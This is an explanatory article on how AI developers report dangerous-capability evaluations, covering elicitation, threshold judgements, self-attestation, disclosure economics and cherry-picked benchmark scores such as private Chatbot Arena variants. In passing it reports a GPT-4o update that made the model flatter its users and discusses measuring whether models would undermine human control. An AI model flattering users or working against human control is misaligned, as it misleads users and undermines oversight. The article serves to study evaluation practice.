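# Publishing AI Evaluation Results: Selective Reporting, Self-Attestation and Verification

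## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and how their results become public

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. The usual examples are making a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models, mostly before release, and publish part of what they find in a model report, which some companies call a model card and others a system card. The names are interchangeable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, describes itself as a model card on its opening page.

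Most people see the results as a number or a single sentence. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that, in its judgement, Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. It added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That summary leaves out which tests Anthropic ran, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how close the model came to the threshold, all of which anyone relying on it would want to know. The full model report includes some of these details, and Anthropic keeps the rest private.

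Model reports began as short "model cards". In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a card stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI later used the name "system card", and its March 2023 card for GPT-4 already described experts' attempts to get the model to help with weapons. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a card, critics told Fortune (2025) that the company had broken commitments it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google now publishes cards routinely, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists them even for music and robotics models. In some places the law requires developers to publish part of this material.

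What developers report still varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found more than ten reported biology and chemistry tests for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, with human scores for comparison, and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

### What the tests look like

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a benchmark might count how many of five hundred programming problems a model solves. A dangerous-capability evaluation can have the same format, but people use its score as evidence about a particular way the model could contribute to serious harm. Developers can advertise a high programming score, but they may have to add precautions or restrict who gets the model if it scores high on a weapons test.

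*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the main forms of dangerous-capability evaluation. Question sets are the cheapest. The model answers questions in some field, often open-ended ones, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. The institute calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts, but still warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

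In agent tasks, the model gets tools and has to work through many steps by itself. A common format comes from hacking competitions. Testers hide a "flag" in a target computer, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag, so scoring is easy to automate.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get harmful help from the model. They either follow a scripted scenario or pursue an open goal such as "make a lot of money". This reveals much more detail than a question set but costs much more, and testers usually run each scenario only once.

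Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what people worry about. Some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the uplift. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. These studies are slow, and the institute considers it impractical to run them for every danger on the list.

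Whatever form the evaluation takes, the score depends partly on the testers' elicitation, which is their effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. If they make little effort, a capable model can get a low score. The AI Security Institute concedes that its own methods have a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

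A model's score can also depend on its safeguards, the measures that stop it from using or revealing an ability it has, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filters that block them. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A weapons test could give very different scores for the two, and both would be correct, because the Mythos score would describe what the model can do and the Fable score what the product lets a customer do.

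Developers set out how much danger is too much in safety frameworks, which are published policies that say which capabilities trigger which precautions. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The trigger points are called capability thresholds, and developers mostly define them in words. At OpenAI, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Google calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "Critical Capability Levels". It adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Google also admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Because the thresholds are not themselves test scores, someone has to judge whether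 a model's scores show that it has reached one.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready for release. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help a person with a biology degree make a known pathogen. This developer is invented, but the steps in the example are typical.

Nobody can test the threshold directly, so the staff choose a stand-in: 100 questions about why laboratory procedures with harmless viruses went wrong. They considered an uplift study but dropped it because it would have delayed the launch. The model report will normally give the test's name and a short description. It will not mention the uplift study or include the questions. There are decent reasons to withhold the questions. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by government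 testing bodies, points out that test questions about weapons can themselves help an attacker, and that published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models.

The staff next choose which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved copies, or snapshots, and the one due for release refuses to answer 20 of the 100 questions. Each refusal would count as a wrong answer, so the staff test a "helpful-only" copy from three weeks earlier, which never had the refusal training. This is good practice if the aim is to measure ability, but readers may not be told about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 does disclose the version, though a hurried reader could easily get it wrong. The summary of findings opens by stating that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several of the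 biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering the scores.

The invented developer also chooses the test settings. It lets the model search the scientific literature, caps the length of its reasoning, and writes a prompt that staff have refined on separate practice questions. Model reports tend to mention some of this. Small changes in the setup can matter more than they seem to. Anthropic recently updated the software for a virology test with images so that newer models could use their thinking settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably does not regard these shifts as meaningful, which implies that a gap of three or four points between two models on this test is not meaningful either.

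The staff run the test five times and get 56, 58, 61, 57 and 63 correct answers, an average of 59. They could also count a question as solved if the model gets it right in any of the five runs, which gives a score of 74. It would be honest to publish either figure, but the report will usually include only one. The higher figure is relevant if an attacker could ask five times and recognise the right answer; otherwise, the average fits better.

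For comparison, twelve virologists take the same test without the model and average 62. The developer decides who counts as an expert, how long they get and whether they may use the internet, but the reader typically sees only the average and perhaps the number of experts. Depending on the scoring rule, the model is slightly below the experts or well above them. The scores are also subject to statistical noise. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, which is roughly the range of scores to expect with other questions of the same kind. By the same arithmetic, a single run with 59 correct answers has an interval of about 49 to 68, which includes the experts' average.

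A committee then reviews the score, the expert average and some notes from red-teamers, who found that the model was confidently wrong about quantities. It decides that the model is below the threshold. The public statement is: "The model performs below expert level on virology troubleshooting and does not reach our biological threshold." This contains nothing false, but it omits the 74, the committee's reasoning and the score that would have changed the committee's decision.

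In practice, too, developers have to use judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an RNA sequence design task that 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology had also attempted. Over eight attempts, the model did better than three quarters of them on design and nine tenths on prediction, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers. Anthropic still determined that the model was below "CB-2", its threshold for replacing the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. The decisive evidence came mostly from people who had worked with the model. They reported that it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

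This is a defensible way to decide, since two hours of data analysis is a small part of a weapons programme. But readers can't tell what result would have crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's identical verdict on the next model but complained that readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results would exceed a threshold, and describes this as a longer-term ambition.

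### Four kinds of statement

A model report mixes statements of very different standing, often within a paragraph. It helps to sort them.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221 | Compare it with other scores, or repeat the test with access to the model and the questions |
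| Interpretation | Anthropic concludes that its models can design DNA that evades some screening checks, but not reliably | Ask whether the result supports it (Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 pathogen in 10) |
| Decision about a threshold | OpenAI treats its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry | Compare it with the wording of the safety framework and with the published results |
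| Bare assurance | Anthropic states that internal measures, many of them redacted, show no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI | Believe it or not |

Threshold decisions are the easiest to misread because they sound like findings. OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent "High" in biological capability as a precaution. Its framework uses that label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. Someone who saw only the label would think the tests had shown more than they did. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. By the time it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Either statement might lead to the same safeguards, but only the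 second is a claim about what the model can do.

The raw result in the table is self-reported. The developer both measured and published it, which is a conflict of interest. But when a developer publishes its method with the score, other people can find errors. They can object to the choice of test, notice that the experts had less time than the model, or get a different number when they run the test themselves. Sometimes the developer finds the mistake. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had run them with the wrong configuration.

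The assurance in the last row is a self-attestation. The developer states that a condition is met but withholds the evidence a reader would need to check it. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the measures are sensitive, which may well be true, but the reader still has only the company's reputation to go on. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an article on eight release documents from four developers, starts from the premise that the public now relies on these documents to hold a model to account, even where the evidence that matters most for the decision remains inside the company.

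Whether a claim is self-report or self-attestation depends on how much of the method the developer publishes with it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, for its evaluation approach, which is inconvenient, but readers can follow the reference. A score whose method isn't published anywhere is hardly better than an assurance. A developer that publishes only the sentence "below our threshold" is attesting, however good the underlying tests were.

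## Why developers publish results, and what silence tells a reader

Developers began publishing safety results years before any law required it, and one of several reasons they continue is that they made public commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies that have one. A company with a published framework can still skip a test or withhold the result, but critics can then cite the framework against it, as Google's critics did over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

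Employees can do the same, at some risk to their jobs. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections to give the public some assurance that companies follow their own policies. Companies rarely make their internal arguments public, so it's hard to say how much staff pressure achieves. Pressure from rivals is easier to see. DeepSeek looks careless when Anthropic reports biology and chemistry tests and DeepSeek reports none.

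Governments want evaluation results because they have to write rules for a technology that changes faster than legislation does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, calls this an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people unprotected. California responds by having companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices, which government bodies can then check and learn from.

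Publication also exposes mistakes. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, but outside experts might have spotted it. The article also argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know at once so that they can prepare. That is a good reason to tell those few people quickly, though a weaker one for telling the public.

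*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) looked at the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for public-sector buyers, and advised local governments not to rely on them for rigorous technical evaluation. It notes that voluntary disclosures tend to be selective and risk-averse, and model cards may have the same problem.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

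Altman had a point, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also a very good model. But keeping a product off the market is an expensive way to advertise it, and defenders can't patch flaws that nobody has told them about. In this case, marketing and safety were both reasons to make the announcement. Both are also reasons to publish a low danger score that reassures a corporate customer. When a result is merely embarrassing, for instance when a safeguard fails in testing or a rival's model refuses harmful requests more reliably, only safety is a reason to publish it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to show their systems in a favourable light. It also uses the term "safetywashing" for creating an appearance of safety through disclosures that do little to improve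 it.

In Ding's model, a laboratory's motive for warning about a hazard matters even when the warning is true. The laboratory finds a verifiable hazard and decides whether to warn. A warning lets defenders act, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may then speed up, which makes an accident more likely. Suppose the laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It will then warn only when the benefit of better defences outweighs the danger from a faster rival, so its warnings reduce the overall risk. If it also gets a reward for warning, it may warn even when doing so increases the overall risk. Ding has subsidies in mind, but good publicity would have the same effect.

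### Cotra's argument for open evidence

A decent summary of the results would satisfy most of these motives, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need the evidence itself. The essay is specifically about the danger that humanity loses control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives personal views.

Cotra's starting point is that the science is very young, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

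An auditor would have little to check in AI companies' safety claims. An accountant can check a company's revenue because people broadly agree on what revenue is. But AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, according to Cotra, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. It is therefore too early to talk about verifying safety claims.

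Cotra also thinks that reducing the risk permanently will probably require technical standards enforced across the industry and across borders. Nobody can write those standards without knowing what companies do now and how well it works, so the immediate need is much more evidence. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge the difficult questions for themselves.

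Cotra expects publishing results to have three benefits. Companies would learn from each other, mostly through public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately with a competitor. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less than employees do from faster AI development, could take part. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

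The premise about auditing is the most open to dispute. Developers already make some claims that are precise enough to check, such as which snapshot they tested and how many times they ran the test. The Carnegie report is more optimistic about verification for similar reasons. Cotra doesn't deny that audits are useful, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they should come first.

The argument is also weaker for weapons than for loss of control. Testers have better methods for weapons risks, including uplift studies, and the evidence is more dangerous to publish. For example, a transcript of a model correctly explaining how to make a pathogen would be excellent evidence, but it could also help a reader make one.

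Instead of publishing the evidence, developers can show it to a few trusted outsiders. Cotra's companion essay, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how METR tried this with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could see everything, and when the group could finally talk to more people, considerations came up that it had not thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

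This is one participant's account, but it supports the claim that outsiders can't always say in advance which facts will matter. In the essay's ideal, everyone can see nearly everything an AI researcher can see. Cotra admits that companies would then lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States a large part of its lead over China. METR also falls short of the ideal. Its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share models, explained the method but left out METR's prompts and code.

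Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes the more modest proposal that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A safety case is a company's argument that its model is safe enough, while a risk report compiles the evidence about the risk, whether or not it supports that conclusion.

### What the reasons for secrecy cover

The best reason to withhold information is that it would help an attacker. Such information includes prompts that get past a model's safeguards, unpatched software flaws, and a model's best answers about pathogens. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models against such prompts, proposes publishing aggregate results and sharing the detailed evidence only with affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, publishing summaries of benchmark results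 and reporting the details of unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, the usual practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify hiding how many times staff ran a test, how the human experts did on it, or what score would have crossed the threshold. At most, an attacker could learn from a high score which company's model to try. This reason for secrecy can also stop applying, since a flaw is much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the patch.

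Developers have a reason to keep test questions and answers private, and perhaps some of the method for generating them, because published questions may end up in training data. That risk doesn't justify withholding the scores, a few sample questions, or any part of a test they no longer use.

The risk of helping competitors is a reason to withhold more, because competitors can learn from very little. According to Ding, OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A developer could reasonably fear that publishing any striking result from an unreleased model will spur its rivals on. Once the model is on sale, though, rivals can buy access and test it themselves, so withholding results protects less. The reason also doesn't extend to safety methods, at least for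 a company that wants the whole industry to be safe. Cotra wants companies to publish these methods in enough detail for competitors to copy them.

Commercial secrecy protects training code, model designs, data and customer information, whether or not the model is on sale. It doesn't explain why a developer hasn't published an unflattering score for a released product, although the company's lawyers may consider the score confidential too.

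The security reasons for withholding results mostly apply to public disclosure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that where public detail would be risky, companies give their full methods and results to a government AI safety institute, which would then write a public summary. That would help officials make policy, but it would help Cotra's outside scientists much less, because they would still be reading a summary.

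### What a reader can infer from silence

Outside readers can't tell whether a developer left out a result for a good reason or a bad one. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since around 1980, and their first answer was surprisingly optimistic.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but doesn't have to reveal it. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller gains nothing from being vague and so prints the true number.

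*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, shows the process step by step. Suppose that students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The rest average 2.9, so an employer treats a silent student as a 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal their average. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

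Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, also published in 1981, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several facts to report or conceal. The result rests on a strong assumption, which Milgrom stated explicitly, that the buyer can verify both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't hurt the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager with nothing to report can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have nothing to report.

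The effect is easy to calculate. Let a firm's quality be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1; for an AI developer, think of 1 as very safe. The firm has evidence of its quality with probability q, and any evidence it publishes is checkable. Let t be the quality that readers attribute to a silent firm. A firm with evidence publishes if its quality is above t and otherwise keeps quiet. The silent firms are then a mixture:

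- firms without evidence, which make up a share 1 − q of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2;
- firms hiding evidence, which make up a share qt and have an average quality of t/2.

If readers are right on average, t must equal the average quality of the mixture:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

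| Chance that a firm has evidence (q) | Quality below which it stays silent (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of firms have evidence (q = 0.5), those with results below t = 0.41 stay silent, but most silent firms have no result to hide. At q = 0.9, two thirds of silent firms are hiding one. Readers judge the average quality of silent firms correctly, but they can't tell which firms are hiding results. At q = 0.9, they therefore assign a quality of 0.24 both to a firm hiding a result of 0.05 and to a firm that never ran the test, whose expected quality is 0.5. As q approaches 1, t falls to 0, which is Grossman's result.

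All of this depends on readers being able to check what a firm publishes. If they can't, a firm of quality 0.1 can claim 0.9 as easily as a firm that really is 0.9, so readers learn nothing from the claim and treat both as average. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify, partly because nobody knows what "best" means. A developer's claim that a model is "below our threshold" is often of this kind. Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't check was a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. A warranty wouldn't work for an engineered pandemic, because no company could compensate for the losses.

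### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Readers can check only some of the results developers publish. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it, but almost nobody outside the company can rerun a biology test that uses private questions and a helpful-only snapshot.

Readers' estimate of the probability that a result exists, q, depends on the test. If a company's safety framework commits it to testing every major model for help with biological weapons, q is close to 1 for that test, and a missing result should worry people. For an expensive uplift study that the company never mentioned, q might be 0.3 or lower, and silence means little. A promise to run a specific test is therefore useful even before there are results, because it makes later silence more informative. But a company that expects bad news, and expects readers to notice if it withholds the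 result, may prefer not to run the test.

The models also assume that readers are sceptical. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI model reports get very little feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

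The simple versions assume that publishing is free, but Smith's notes add a fixed cost, following work by Robert Verrecchia and others. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a firm facing a cost of 0.1 stays silent if its result is below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has a result. For an AI developer, the costs include security reviews and lost secrets, so it may be silent about a mediocre result because publishing wasn't worth the cost.

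The assumption that fits AI evaluations worst is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Any buyer prefers more apples, but a high score on a hacking test may impress investors, alarm regulators and spur on competitors. In Ding's model, the laboratories furthest ahead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold findings of danger more often than the others do. Silence may therefore come from the company with the most worrying model. Smith also describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke another party into harming the firm, so the firm may disclose only middling results.

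Grossman's argument also depends on buyers punishing silence by paying less. Someone who uses a chatbot to write marketing copy has little reason to pay less for one whose developer skipped a virology test. The people at risk from a pandemic are mostly not the ones choosing which model to buy.

Evidence from simpler markets is consistent with this. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews literature on voluntary nutrition labels, which finds that makers of good products disclose and makers of bad ones often don't. But Smith notes that managers in ordinary firms volunteer bad forecasts more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. OpenAI may have had similar motives when it announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra.

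Milgrom also considered buyers with limited attention. If the salesman has N facts and the buyer can take in only k of them, the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer in the model expects this and assumes that none of the unreported facts is better than the worst reported one. A developer with sixty test scores and room for ten in its launch announcement is in the salesman's position. Its readers could make the same correction as Milgrom's buyer, but only if they knew that there were sixty scores.

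## Cherry-picking in benchmark scores

Cherry-picking is selective reporting that keeps the results most favourable to the publisher. A developer can do it without leaving out a whole test. Before a launch, staff run many benchmarks on many versions of a model under many settings, which gives them many scores to choose from. The problem is clearest in benchmarks of ordinary abilities, because outsiders can often run them too and developers want high scores, whereas they usually prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

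### What a developer can select

The most obvious choice is which benchmarks to show. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid professional work. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of economically important tasks. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for omitting GDPval, but there was some reason to expect a poor result. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the graphs at OpenAI's next big launch "somewhat selected" too, though readers could click through to the rest.

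A developer can also test one version of a model and sell another. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs a visual puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-1, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the released version was different from the one ARC Prize had tested.

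The o3 announcement also shows how more computing can raise a score. o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize published both figures, but anyone who quoted only the second was selecting the larger computing budget as well as the higher score.

Even within one benchmark, the choice of tasks matters. ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same nonprofit, puts models in unfamiliar 2D games without giving them the rules or the goal, and scores them on how many actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses private games, and 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the same test software, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's preferred settings, it reached 38.3% on the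 public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that figure with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score came from the leaderboard, so the two models were tested on different games and with different setups. It isn't clear which model the mismatch helped, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol scored higher on them than on the private ones.

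The number of attempts can matter just as much. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do, was "within four attempts". If the attempts are independent, the score for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. At the low end, every task is equally hard and the model fails 30% of the time, so it fails all four attempts on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of tasks. At the high end, it always solves 99.2% of the tasks and never solves the others. Someone who plans to let the model try each task only once would want to know its single-attempt score.

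Finally, a score can look more impressive when it is compared with a low score from a different setup. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published the pair, later explained that the two scores came from different setups. In the same setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

TNW also reported Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. One was the score of a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which OpenAI changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, which is true but doesn't easily explain a drop of nearly ten points. Some of the edits raised Anthropic's scores, though, so the changes look at least partly like the result of haste.

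### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Publishing only the best score misleads readers even if the developer measures every score honestly. Suppose a developer has N equally good versions of a model, each with true score μ. Each measured score is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The developer publishes the highest score.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) its density. All N errors fall below x standard deviations with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

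c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

so the published score exceeds the true one by c(N) × s on average. A computer can evaluate the integral, but there is a quick check for N = 10. The largest of ten errors has an even chance of falling below x when Φ(x)^10 = 0.5. That makes Φ(x) about 0.933, and x about 1.5.

| Versions tested (N) | Average exaggeration | In points, if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
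| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 |

The exaggeration grows quickly at first and then slowly as a developer tries more versions. With ten versions, it is already about three quarters as large as with 27.

In practice the versions differ, and then choosing the best score also tends to choose a better model. Let the true scores vary around their average with standard deviation t, again normally. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the best of them exceeds the average by c(N) × √(s² + t²). A share t²/(s² + t²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck that won't last. For 27 versions and s = 10:

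| True spread between versions (t) | Lead of the best score over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

When the versions differ a lot, the best one's lead is larger, but more of it reflects real differences between them. A developer that picks the best of 27 very different versions and sells that one hasn't exaggerated its score much. The score may still make the product look better than it is, because choosing a version by its benchmark score favors whatever the benchmark happens to reward.

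### The Leaderboard Illusion

The main evidence that developers do this comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, an influential public leaderboard. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating players' strength from pairwise contests. On the Arena's scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

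This method accounts for the strength of opponents and doesn't require every pair of models to be compared directly. But it assumes an unbiased sample of results, and the sample is biased if a company can discard the scores it dislikes.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. They became interested after noticing in 2024 that visitors seemed to see one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once. They then gathered data on about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

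Private variants appear on the site under aliases. To count them, the researchers collected about 5,800 random contests from January to March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 variants to Meta, all tested in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Another ten came from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

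Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. By the noise-only calculation above, testing 27 equally good variants would exaggerate the top score by 2.0s. Meta's variants may have differed a lot in quality, in which case more of any lead was real. But the Arena didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, and critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version. If they were right, customers didn't benefit from even the real part of the lead.

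The researchers estimated the possible gain by simulating variants with an average score of 1200, generating contests between models, and recording the best score as the number of variants rose to 50. They report the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text but about 100 points from just ten in a summary box. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose from several private scores while the other developer submitted only once.

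They also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them on the leaderboard. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

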